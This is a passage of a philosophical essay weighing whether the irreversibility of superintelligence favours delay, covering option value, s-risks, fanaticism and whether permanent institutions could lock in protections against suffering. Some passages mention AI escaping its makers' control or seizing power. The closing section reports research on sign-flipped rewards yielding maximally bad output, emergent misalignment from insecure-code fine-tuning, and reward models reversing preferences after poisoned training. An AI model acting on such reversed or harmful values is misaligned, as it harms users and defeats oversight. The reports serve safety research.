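Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the land where it grows, but an oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is oil off the coast of California. In the oil case, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for at least some drilling. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, the economist Charlier also examines the case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

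If superintelligence is like the oil, waiting is worth 7.41 and people should build now. But some of the relevant questions are more like the botany. Philosophers can study whether digital minds can suffer, and governments can try out international inspection, before anyone builds a superintelligent system. It is harder to study in advance how a system far more capable than its makers will behave, and experience with weaker systems may be misleading.

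How much people must build in order to learn also matters. Fisher and Hanemann criticise a model in which any development, however small, reveals everything. An exploratory well is useful because it is much smaller than an oil field and doesn't commit anyone to drilling the rest. A first superintelligence would be a good experiment only if its makers could confine it and shut it down. If it could escape their control, building it might itself be the irreversible step.

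### Waiting can close options too

The example assumes that people who wait can still build later on the same terms. The OECD gives climate policy as a case where waiting itself does permanent harm. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which seems a reason to wait for better science, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. A correct comparison has to include both the unrecoverable spending and the warming.

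Something similar could happen with superintelligence if a ban lapses before research is complete. Suppose a less careful developer builds it during the waiting period, with a 10% chance of disaster instead of 2%. Waiting is then worth −0.95. If the chance of this happening is about 15%, it cancels the whole advantage of waiting. War or a pandemic could also destroy civilisation before it can use the research. If such an event leaves nothing of value or disvalue, its probability must stay below about 16% for waiting to remain the better choice.

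Measures to delay superintelligence can also do permanent damage. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers whether to create a strong world government to prevent terrorists from killing everyone with engineered diseases. The government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at all later times. A certain loss of 5% is larger than a 1% chance of losing everything, so creating the government would be a mistake. A world authority that enforced a ban on superintelligence could be a mistake for the same reason, unless it prevented a disaster much worse than extinction. Vast suffering would be such a disaster, so the authority might be justified despite the permanent damage, provided it didn't itself make vast suffering more likely.

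### Who will hold the option?

An option is worth having only if the people who hold it later will use it well. The best-known discussion of this problem is about human extinction. Some philosophers argue that humanity should try to survive even if its future might be bad, because wiser descendants could choose not to settle space if they saw that it would do harm. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this possibility has value but think the value is small.

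They reason that the descendants would need good values, an accurate picture of what space settlement would involve, and the willingness to give up a large economic gain for moral reasons. They would also have to stop everyone else from leaving. Partial progress on each wouldn't be enough, because someone has to call off the settlement. People capable of that would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. The futures with the most suffering probably have indifferent or malicious rulers, who would go ahead, so option value is missing where it would help most. In their model, when the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option is worth only 0.07.

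DiGiovanni similarly argues that futures with s-risks, like futures in which humanity dies out, tend to be ones where ordinary human values no longer determine what happens, for example because AI systems have permanently taken power. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, adds that the appeal to wise descendants is circular. It assumes that humanity will use its options well, but people who doubt that humanity's future will be good do so largely because they expect humanity to use its power badly. A civilisation with advanced technology would also be hard to shut down, especially if it has sent out self-copying probes.

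These objections lend some support to the argument from irreversibility, because they imply that people can't count on correcting a disaster after building superintelligence, so the option they have beforehand is the important one. But the objections also apply, less severely, to the people who will have that option after a long delay. Someone who thinks today's developers are too reckless to trust needs a reason to expect better of their successors. More safety research would be one reason, and the decline of the companies now competing to build superintelligence might be another. If society became a dictatorship in the meantime, that would be a reason to expect worse.

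Later generations could also misuse the option by being too cautious. Suppose they would recognise every coming disaster but would sometimes refuse to build even when it was safe. In the example, waiting would lose its advantage if they refused more than about 16% of safe systems. If they never refused a safe system, waiting would keep its advantage even if they missed nearly four disasters in five. Refusals matter more here because the chance of disaster is only 2%, so nearly every system they might refuse would have been good. If disasters were more common, or much worse, refusing too often would be the smaller mistake.

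### How likely are the worst futures?

The 2% in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same payoffs and full learning, waiting is better than building now only if the chance of disaster is above about 0.5%.

DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but doesn't give a figure. One reason to think them improbable is that there is no direct evidence of them, and another is that most intelligent agents have some goal other than creating suffering. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody has yet had the technology to cause suffering on this scale, so the record would be empty even if the risk were high.

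Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future rulers will want with what people today would want after long reflection. The two might agree, they might be unrelated, or the rulers might value exactly what people today would most want to avoid. There are so many possible goals that an unrelated one is much more likely than an exact opposite. This is a good reason to think deliberate torture on a cosmic scale is improbable. It is a much weaker reason to think vast suffering is improbable as a by-product, because a ruler with an unrelated goal wouldn't try to cause suffering or to prevent it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects.

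Anthis comes closer to giving numbers, having scored many arguments about whether humanity's expansion into space would be good on balance and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods of combining rough judgements gave each answer, not the probability of an s-risk, and Anthis warns readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

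Suppose the chance of extinction is one in ten and the worst s-risks are a hundred times less likely, or one in a thousand. If such a disaster is worth −100, building now is better than waiting (9.89 against 9.49). If it is worth −1,000, waiting is better. If it is worth −10,000, waiting to learn is still best, but never building is slightly better than building now. So a low probability doesn't by itself answer someone who expects the disaster to be a thousand times as bad as the good outcome is good. Given the populations a single star might support, a defender of the argument could choose a much larger number.

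### Very small probabilities

If there is no limit to how bad the disaster can be, a bad enough one can decide the choice however unlikely it is. In the example, if the disaster has a value of −10¹⁰, even a one in ten billion chance of it makes waiting for full knowledge better than building. Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong if it leads here. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss override any ordinary outcome that is certain.

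Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid this. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The next ticket offers 99.9% of that chance and ten times as many years, and so on. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer. If the years are torment instead, each exchange seems to make things worse, so a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of immense torment ends up ranked as worse than one year of torment for certain.

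There are three possible responses. The reckless response is to accept the result. The timid response is to hold that, past some point in the series, ten times as much suffering no longer outweighs a slightly lower probability. The third is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first. All three are hard to accept. The timid response requires allowing an enormous increase in suffering for a tiny reduction in the chance that any of it happens, even though it seems sensible at first.

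Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless response. He argues that people who reject it must either let minute differences in probability matter more than any difference in what is at stake, or let their decisions depend on remote facts that they can't affect, such as how well people lived in some vanished civilisation. Christian Tarsney takes a position in between. He starts from the weak rule that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that because people are already very uncertain how much good and bad the universe contains independently of their choices, this rule often requires them to choose the option with the higher expected value, even when that value depends on a fairly small chance. When the chance becomes extremely small, the rule no longer requires this, and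 they may ignore the chance.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Forethought discusses theories that put a ceiling on the value of good futures, so that no future is good enough to justify a sure loss if the chance of reaching it is small enough. For vast suffering, the limit would have to be a floor on how bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be worse than −100, building now would be better than waiting whenever the chance of disaster was below about 0.5%. But such a floor is hard to accept, because in a world already close to it, torturing another billion people would make things almost no worse.

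This dispute matters less if the chance of an s-risk is one in a thousand, since people insure their houses against less likely events without being considered fanatical. It would matter a great deal at one in a trillion. But at odds that small, it is also easy to imagine how refusing to build superintelligence could cause vast suffering. Aliens might fill the space that humanity left empty and treat their creatures worse, or there might already be suffering elsewhere in the universe that only a very advanced civilisation could relieve. Anyone who lets one remote possibility decide the matter has to consider the others too, and nobody knows how they balance. Beckers's argument faces the same problem because it relies on how much an AI might suffer.

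### The equally permanent good tail

So far, the example has compared an extreme disaster with a moderate success. But whatever can make a terrible future permanent and vast might do the same for a wonderful one. Forethought observes that a dictator with a perfectly stable regime could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

A symmetric view, such as classical utilitarianism, has to count this good tail in full. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a permanent outcome worth +100, alongside the 2% chance of −100 and a 96% chance of +10. The two extremes cancel, and building now is worth 9.6. Waiting with full learning is worth 11.02, because people who know what is coming can avoid the bad extreme and keep the good one. The good tail therefore means that permanent renunciation would give up more, but the reason to wait remains.

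To prefer never building over building now, someone would have to give suffering about 5.8 times as much weight as an equal amount of happiness. Many people with suffering-focused views do. DiGiovanni also mentions a common view with a similar effect, in which another miserable life is just as bad however many there already are, while further happy lives matter less and less. On that view, making the best and worst possible futures both larger gives the worst more weight, because the value of the best levels off. Forethought illustrates the part about happy lives with a society of a hundred billion free and very happy people. Common sense rejects exposing that society to a 99.9% risk of painless extinction in return for a 0.1% chance of something better still, however much better it is.

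Vast happiness and vast suffering need not be equally likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to devote far more resources to deliberately creating happiness than to deliberately creating misery, and conclude that settling space would be bad on balance only on fairly strong suffering-focused views. But they are cautious about this conclusion. When they extrapolated today's populations of humans and animals into space, total welfare was positive if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

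Delay also matters less if the good future will last a long time. The 5% loss in the example is reasonable for a benefit that people want soon, but a civilisation that will flourish for a billion years loses only a hundred-millionth of that time by starting ten years late. This is why Bostrom, who regretted every delay in settling space, still thought that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk first. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance of losing the future altogether in the meantime. Suppose the good outcome is worth 100, the disaster is worth −100 and has a probability of 2%, and each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of a collapse that leaves nothing. If research could eventually reveal which outcome would happen, it would be worth waiting at most about twenty years for the answer.

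## Could the same permanence secure protections against suffering?

On an extreme suffering-focused view, the example in the last section favoured never building superintelligence, because a good outcome was worth nothing and a disaster was worth −100. But the example gave a future without superintelligence a value of 0, as though nothing terrible could happen in it. Suppose instead that such a future has an expected value of −3 because it carries its own risk of vast suffering, and that a well-made superintelligence would remove this risk for good. Building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.98 × 0 − 0.02 × 100 = −2, which is better than −3. Someone who cares only about suffering would now have a reason to build it, though perhaps after a period of research.

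The backups, resets and AI officials that could preserve a torturer's orders could preserve a ban on torture equally well, because error correction works the same way whatever the stored text means. A society that used them this way would have achieved protective lock-in, the lock-in of rules or values that prevent severe suffering. This reply to the argument from irreversibility can therefore appeal to the people that argument is most likely to persuade.

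### An open society may not stay open

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. For example, a parliament that can repeal any law can repeal its ban on torture, and a society open to every change could be taken over by people who would end that openness.

Let b be a society's yearly chance of entering a state of severe suffering that never ends. As with any permanent state, if b stays constant, even at a small value, the society will almost certainly enter it eventually unless something else prevents it.

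Other things could happen first. Let g be the yearly chance that the society secures a lasting protection, and e the yearly chance that it dies out. If these chances stay constant and no two of the events happen in the same year, the chance that the bad state comes first is

b / (b + g + e).

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its prospects, or about one in a million per year. If such a disaster is the only other possible ending, and the yearly chance of the bad state, b, is one in 100,000, the bad state comes first 91% of the time. If the society also has a nine in 100,000 chance each year of securing a lasting protection, the chance that the bad state comes first falls to about 10%.

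The formula shows that a low yearly risk of bad lock-in does not by itself make bad lock-in unlikely in the long run. If all three chances were a thousand times smaller, the society would on average take a thousand times longer to reach one of the possible fates, but the odds between them would be the same. Similarly, a constitution that prevents bad lock-in for 10,000 years and then collapses spares everyone who would have suffered in that time, but afterwards the society faces the old odds again.

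The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that b stays constant. If b starts at one in 10,000 and halves every thousand years, the society has only about a 13% chance of entering the bad state, however long it lasts. But something would have to keep lowering the risk for thousands of years, and that would itself be a lasting protection. It might consist of humane customs, independent courts and many separate centres of power, with no AI system in charge of enforcing them.

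Also, b covers only states that are both permanent and full of severe suffering. A dull, pious world government that lasted forever would be a bad lock-in but not an s-risk. And if permanent rule requires advanced AI, b is close to zero for a society without it. The argument is therefore strongest against a society that bans superintelligence but keeps AGI, because it would have the means of permanent rule and might have no permanent limit on how rulers could use them.

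### What a superintelligence might prevent

According to Sotala and Gloor, a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it established itself as a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton, as could a world in which everyone came to share the same goals, but they thought neither was particularly likely to happen soon. Whether a superintelligent singleton would prevent suffering depends on its values. Sotala and Gloor discuss several kinds of suffering that one with suitable values could stop.

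One kind of risk comes from competition. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's scenario of a world in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive, and anxious or unhappy ones might work better. Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. If it doesn't, a firm with miserable workers might grow by 6% a year while a humane firm that started at the same size grows by 5%. After 500 years, the first firm would be over a hundred times as large as the second.

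Everyone might regret this result and still be unable to avoid it. Sotala and Gloor compare it with military spending. Nearly all countries would benefit if every country halved its army and spent the money on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to go first. A singleton could ban the profitable misery everywhere at once without losing its position, because it has no rivals.

Deliberate cruelty is another kind. The Romans watched gladiators, some of them convicted criminals, fight for entertainment, and many people today still think criminals deserve to suffer. With better technology, a society could keep its prisoners alive in torment indefinitely, or stage fantasy wars in which the computer-controlled characters can feel pain. Players of games today often kill thousands of opponents. If a billion people each played against a thousand sentient characters, there would be a trillion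 victims, more than a hundred times the world's present population.

Dividing up the cosmos fairly would not solve this. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence whose makers instruct it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. If one person in a million used the gift to torture others, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 people doing so. A singleton could enforce a common limit on cruelty and otherwise let the owners do as they pleased.

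Suffering could also come from undirected change. Happiness seems to require many things to go right together, whereas one serious failure can be enough to cause misery. Psychologists have found that people on average never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from a marriage or a new job almost disappears. Sotala and Gloor infer that if evolution and competition push society in more or less random directions, this could eventually cause a great deal of suffering, which a singleton could prevent by steering society's development. They also mention contrary evidence, such as a study that found people in the slums of Calcutta more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. But the study mostly measured how people judged their lives, not how often they felt bad.

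Some suffering may end without anyone forbidding it. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are mostly lazy and not evil. On this view, people keep animals in factory farms because this is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. A singleton would add little protection in such cases. It would matter most where causing suffering remains the cheapest way to get something people want, or where people want the suffering itself.

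An argument by Carl Shulman further narrows the need for a singleton. He imagines civilisations that build some computers to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness could make happiness greater than suffering overall. A singleton with no compassion might prevent this. But the argument concerns only the overall balance, and leaves open that some civilisations would create suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance to extort concessions from others.

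All these cases are thought experiments, and none shows how likely the suffering is. Prevention also doesn't always seem to require superhuman intelligence. A world authority staffed by human-level AI could also ban miserable digital workers or cruel games. Superintelligence would matter if nothing weaker could gain enough power to enforce a rule everywhere, or if nothing weaker could understand what it was inspecting.

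### What a protective rule would need

The rule would need to define the treatment it prohibits, because a ban on all suffering would absurdly outlaw grief, hard exercise and much of ordinary life. The definition would probably have to require that the suffering be both intense and inescapable. Rights-based theories offer a reason for the second condition. Sotala and Gloor note that enormous suffering with no meaningful option to escape could violate a mind's right to autonomy.

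Lawmakers could instead regulate how people design minds. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that differences between degrees of bliss could motivate minds without their ever needing to suffer. If that is possible, a law could permit only such designs for digital workers. Inspectors could then examine each design once rather than monitor every mind that uses it. The law would not protect animals or people who already exist.

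The rule would also have to state whom it protects. Sotala and Gloor cite an American scientific committee that concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of pain. It is less clear which computer programs should count. An indifferent civilisation might create enormous numbers of victims by accident if very simple algorithms can suffer, but such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. Suppose a type of program has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, and companies run ten trillion copies. The expected number of sufferers is 100 billion, but either all the copies can suffer or none can. If they can, and a permanent rule wrongly excluded them, the mistake could never be corrected.

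Enforcing such protections would require monitoring computation, which a regime doesn't need to do merely to survive. A tyrant could ignore a man who torments simulated people in his cellar, because the man is no threat to him, but a protective authority could not. By Bostrom's estimate of the brain's processing power, a computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second could run a thousand human minds, and from outside it might look the same as one that forecasts the weather.

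The authority could limit the intrusion by licensing only the largest machines and having AI inspectors examine the programs on them and report only violations. But cheaper computing would weaken this arrangement, as it would weaken a ban on superintelligence. The authority would eventually have to either inspect private homes or tolerate small-scale cruelty and concentrate on preventing vast suffering.

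Distant settlements pose a different problem, because nobody at home could respond in time to what happened there. A civilisation that wanted only to outlive the Earth could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take only a few years to arrive. If it spread further, each expedition would need to carry the rule and its enforcers from the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would work if each expedition had stable values. The settlements might come to apply those values differently, but they could carry identical, perfectly preserved procedures for settling such differences if they ever met.

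This would fail if even one group left without being bound by the rule and founded its own society. The authority would therefore have to control space travel until its own settlers held all the accessible resources. Such control would severely restrict freedom and would not reassure anyone who fears a world government.

Finally, someone would have to decide unclear cases. An AGI trained to interpret a constitution could do so, but a permanent rule should also be able to adapt to discoveries about who can suffer. The rule could be easier to extend than to weaken. For example, a simple majority might be enough to add a new kind of mind to the protected class, while removing one might require overwhelming evidence that it feels nothing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's idea of stability against everything except chosen sources of change would allow this. They also note that a system able to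 prevent revolutions could still let people change it by voting.

### Why a narrow ban may be easier to agree on

Sotala and Gloor think it much easier to give AI systems goals that merely avoid causing vast suffering than to give them everything humans value. Human values may be complex and fragile, so a small error in describing them could ruin the result. Suppose a full description has 100 independent parts, and designers have a 99% chance of getting each part right. They would get all 100 right only 37% of the time, but they would get a five-part prohibition on causing vast suffering right 95% of the time. Real values don't divide so neatly, and the prohibition would have to define suffering, which may be among the hardest parts to get right.

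A narrow goal could also serve as a backup. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI system might pursue a fuller set of goals as long as it met certain safety criteria, and otherwise switch to a simpler, less ambitious set. They also suggest having an AI system buy time while people work on the larger problem. With a backup goal, it is difficult to find criteria that people with different values can accept, and to ensure that the system switches when, and only when, it should.

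People who disagree about what makes a future good may still agree on what would make it terrible. Utilitarians, defenders of rights and people with suffering-focused views all have reasons to oppose the endless torment of billions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise expect many groups to agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once, and mention that people might want to permanently prevent bad, inflexible values from being locked in.

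The laws of war offer a precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed agreement on superintelligence, describes a convention on conventional weapons that came into force in 1983 and had 128 parties by 2024. They commit to protecting soldiers and civilians from unnecessary and egregious suffering by restricting certain categories of weapon. These states didn't first have to agree on when war is just or which form of government is best. But each had people of its own who might become victims. No state represents digital minds or wild animals, so states would have less to gain for themselves from a treaty to protect those beings.

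Even a narrow ban would have opponents. People who believe the worst criminals deserve unending punishment would reject a rule against it, and farmers might resist one that covered animals. Exempting these cases would win more signatures, but it would exclude some of the beings who most need protection.

Another obstacle is that the parties may not trust one another. Suppose two powers both dislike cruelty, but each could get more work out of miserable digital minds. Each would give them up if it were sure the other would too. But if both expect one power to become much stronger, the other has little reason to trust its promise, because the stronger power could later break the treaty without fear of punishment.

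Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems with the military power to enforce a treaty could solve such commitment problems. The stronger power could still change its mind, but it would no longer control the forces it needed to break the treaty. They present this as speculation, and they think the difficulty of reaching agreement is a significantly larger obstacle to lasting institutions than the economic cost. The arrangement would also mean giving weapons to AI systems that both powers would have to trust more than they trust each other.

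### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on digital minds has begun to address parts of this problem. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* examines policies meant to stop anyone from creating AI systems that matter morally for their own sake. It distinguishes these preventive policies from protective and integrative ones, and favours prevention at least for the near term, preferably with some protective measures as a backup. It concludes that prevention does not require a ban, since there are alternatives.

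Preventing the creation of minds that can suffer has an advantage over a permanent code of treatment, because nobody has to monitor how owners treat them. But the policy has to keep working, and any such minds that somebody creates illegally or without realising it would still need protection.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article, proposes basic private-law rights for AI systems and treats them as the foundation for all further law about AGI. Private law covers matters like property, contracts and compensation for harm. These rights would be most useful to an AI system that can bargain and go to court. A simulated mouse or a character in a game could do neither, so it would need a prohibition that others enforce for it.

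AI developers can already write down the values they want a system to have, as Anthropic did in the constitution it wrote to guide its model Claude (see Caviola, Millership and Saad, 2026, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*). But a company can revise such a document whenever it likes, so it is far from a lasting limit on cruelty.

Informal proposals go further. One would design an AI system's planner to reject every course of action that amplifies permanent, one-sided suffering, while leaving the rest of its values open. This is close to the narrow rule described above, but it would work only if the planner could recognise suffering and predict which actions would make it permanent. Another would draft a constitution for superintelligence as a conceptual exercise. These are early suggestions about what a society might want to store, and they are much less developed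 than the engineering case for storing values over long periods.

### Suffering that would happen anyway

The protections discussed so far are against harm that people or their machines might cause. An s-risk by omission is vast suffering that arises from nature, or from somebody else, and continues because nobody able to stop it does. If such suffering exists, a future without superintelligence could be worse than it looks, even if its inhabitants never harm anyone.

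The nearest candidate is the suffering of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 times as many vertebrates as humans, and far more insects. Most of the smaller animals live very short lives and die painfully. Pearce, whom they quote, argues that only humans or their successors have the technical ability to end such cruelty. People already vaccinate some wild animals, and much better biotechnology might do far more without superintelligence.

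On Earth alone, though, this suffering would probably not be an s-risk as Sotala and Gloor define the term. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years. If complex life continues for another one to two billion years and suffers at the same rate, the future total will be two to four times the past one. That is immense, but hardly "vastly" more than all the suffering so far, as their definition requires. An s-risk by omission would have to include suffering beyond Earth.

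Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that later generations might discover that the universe already contains beings or things they care about, though nobody has found any yet. Their examples include some kind of sentience in fundamental physics, and agents in other parts of the universe whom people could influence through unusual forms of cooperation. They stress that the topic is highly speculative, and that most of the expected value probably comes from discoveries nobody has yet imagined.

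They offer what they call "wild guesses", starting with a 20% chance that the universe turns out to contain such beings. If it does, they guess that future people will spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving existing harm. They also guess that future people will spend 40 times as much on goals that people today would endorse after reflection as on directly opposite goals. To someone who cares only about preventing harm, the harm created is then 1/40, or 2.5%, of those resources, and the harm relieved is 0.20 × 0.25 × 39/40, or about 5%. On these figures, humanity's survival prevents about twice as much harm as it causes. They describe this as an upper bound, because there may be too little existing harm to absorb so much effort.

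DiGiovanni accepts every step except the ratio of 40 to one, which he thinks should be at most ten to one. At that ratio, the harm created rises to 10% and the harm relieved falls to 4.5%, so the conclusion reverses. The two harms are equal at a ratio of 21 to one, and no evidence could distinguish 21 from 10 or 40. DiGiovanni chooses a lower figure because he thinks the agents who spread through space will probably be those who want more life to exist, and they may increase suffering as a by-product. They might even help aliens by making the alien population much larger.

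He has a similar worry about wild animals. Environmentalists, and even many vegans, oppose large-scale intervention in nature, so he doubts that humanity would end wild suffering just because it could. Humanity might take wildlife to other planets instead. A one in a million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with animals adds, on average, as much wildlife as the Earth has, which would cancel the benefit of ending all wild suffering here.

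Brauner and Grosse-Holz report a stranger example from Tomasik of how rescuers might do harm. Even if he and later generations all came to care about sentience in fundamental physics, he expects that those generations would try to make physics more lively, which he would oppose. More power to help benefits the victims only if the people who hold it understand what would help.

Alien civilisations might also cause vast suffering if humanity left space to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people who are pessimistic about human expansion should be even more pessimistic about expansion by others, who are less likely to share human values after reflection. According to DiGiovanni, if aliens would settle the same space with probability p, and their settlement would be x times as bad as humanity's, human expansion is less bad than leaving space to them only when x × p is greater than 1. If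 p is 50%, MacAskill's figure, aliens would have to be more than twice as bad. They would have to be worse still if they arrived billions of years later and could reach less of the space.

Brauner, Grosse-Holz and DiGiovanni are debating whether humanity should survive, a question that a ban on superintelligence would leave open. A human-only civilisation could still look for suffering beyond Earth, and perhaps send probes to relieve it, since Armstrong and Sandberg's probes don't require superintelligence. A superintelligence with humane values would probably act sooner and more skilfully, and might save a great many victims if they exist. But no one has yet found any victims beyond Earth, and taking time to look for them would also let people learn whether a superintelligence could be trusted with the rescue.

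## Is protection as likely to be locked in as harm?

Even if a ban on torture and an order to torture are equally easy to make permanent, they aren't equally likely to become permanent. The likelihood of each also depends on what the people setting up permanent institutions want, and on the ways a well-meant attempt could fail.

### What people aim at

The main reason to expect protection is that people want it. Very few people want others to suffer for its own sake, and a great many would give up a little to prevent it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, notes that even if most people hardly care about digital minds, the minority who do care could offer the majority something in return for treating those minds well. Suppose digital labour accounts for a fifth of the world's income, and decent treatment would add 1% to its cost. Decent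 treatment would then cost 0.2% of world income, which a group earning 5% of that income could pay with 4% of its earnings.

Superintelligence might make such bargains easier, because it could negotiate with very little effort and perhaps draw up contracts that nobody can break. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less from bargaining between groups that each want to fill as much of the cosmos as possible with one thing, since a star used for one group's purpose is usually unavailable to the others. The people who care also need something to bargain with, and under a dictator they might have nothing.

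Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author, is less optimistic. He thinks that if civilisation spreads through space, a near-perfect outcome is about 40 times less likely than outcomes with a lot less happiness. His own hunch was closer to 100 times, but he adjusted it because some other people are more hopeful. A reader replied that they had no idea which outcomes were likely, so they treated them all as about equally probable, and asked whether anyone had a better estimate. Gloor knew of no principled one, but he thought very good futures were a lot more likely than very bad ones, because a civilisation would bring about the good ones on purpose, whereas the very bad ones would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He considered equal odds reasonable for moderately good and moderately bad futures.

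These statements are compatible, because most imperfect outcomes are mixed. But a mixed future can include an s-risk even if its builders aimed at a wonderful future and mostly achieved it. Good aims, like indifferent ones, do little to rule out vast suffering as a by-product.

Such by-products can also arise in many ways. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 5%. But DiGiovanni suggests that people may find it easier to prevent a massive increase in suffering than to achieve a utopia, because a utopia requires many things to go right together, while the increase in suffering may depend on a relatively simple condition.

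The more weight suffering deserves, the more likely protection must be, relative to harm, to outweigh it. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone who is uncertain about ethics should give bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, a benefit outweighs an equally large harm only if it is more than ten times as likely. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and suspects, without much confidence, that improving good futures is usually the higher priority. Gloor thinks that preventing suffering becomes the clear priority only if extreme suffering counts for something like 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much as extreme happiness. A reader objected that his category of people who focus on preventing bad outcomes combines those who would accept no suffering for any amount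 of happiness with those who give suffering only a little extra weight. The first group would judge protective lock-in only by the suffering it prevents.

### Leaving out the wrong minds

A permanent rule against severe suffering may exclude some minds that can suffer. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* describes a neglected danger from AI systems that faithfully follow the values of a society that doesn't prioritise preventing suffering. Such systems could make today's blind spots permanent. DiGiovanni similarly thinks solving the alignment problem would not be enough to prevent s-risks.

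Gloor adds that good intentions could make this mistake more harmful. An AI system with arbitrary goals would also ignore minds its makers had overlooked, but a system with humanlike goals would have more reasons to create them. It might fill virtual-reality games with lifelike characters, or simulate forests full of animals because people find them beautiful.

How much harm the mistake does depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose ten equally numerous kinds of mind can suffer. A permanent rule protects nine of them immediately but never protects the tenth. A society without the rule protects none at first, but each century it has a 2% chance of recognising all ten and protecting them from then on. This takes 50 centuries on average, so if one unit is one kind of mind suffering for a century, the expected total is 500 units. The permanent rule allows one unit every century.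 Its total is lower for about the first 50,000 years and higher after that, and over a million years it reaches 10,000 units, 20 times the expected total without the rule.

This comparison favors the society without the rule by assuming that it stays open for thousands of years and never withdraws the protection it grants. It also assumes that nobody can amend the permanent rule. A rule that later generations could easily extend but not easily weaken would protect nine kinds of mind immediately and could later be extended to the tenth. Even then, somebody would have to want to look for overlooked victims, since a simulated animal can't petition for protection. AI officials trained to apply the founders' opinions might never do so.

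### When an AI almost shares human values

Tomasik uses "near miss" for an AI system whose values are almost human but slightly wrong, perhaps disastrously. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create minds for their own sake. One that tried to fill the galaxy with happy minds, but slightly misunderstood how minds work, might fill it with depressed and schizophrenic minds instead.

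In Tomasik's most extreme case, the system has a perfect description of human values except that a plus sign has become a minus, so it makes the world as bad as possible. He cites a similar human error from the 2016 American presidential campaign. Hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and a campaign IT worker who meant to call the email "illegitimate" typed "legitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done no harm, but the two-letter error gave the hackers access to the account.

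It has also happened in AI research. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model sought low ratings. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, but the same error also reversed a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and the two changes together left it fluent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when given an innocent opening.

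More recent experiments suggest that values can reverse without any such bug. Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training on computer code with security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The 2026 study found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training draw on one pattern that is in the model before the training starts. Blocking the pattern during training prevented the broad change in behaviour, and adding it to a model without the extra training produced the harmful behaviour.

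*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an even closer parallel to Tomasik's minus sign. It concerns reward models, which score other AI systems' answers during training and so help determine what those systems value. After training on 1,000 examples in which harmful answers were preferred in one subject, a leading reward model reversed its preferences in seven others. The reversal was more complete than in the language model it was built from.

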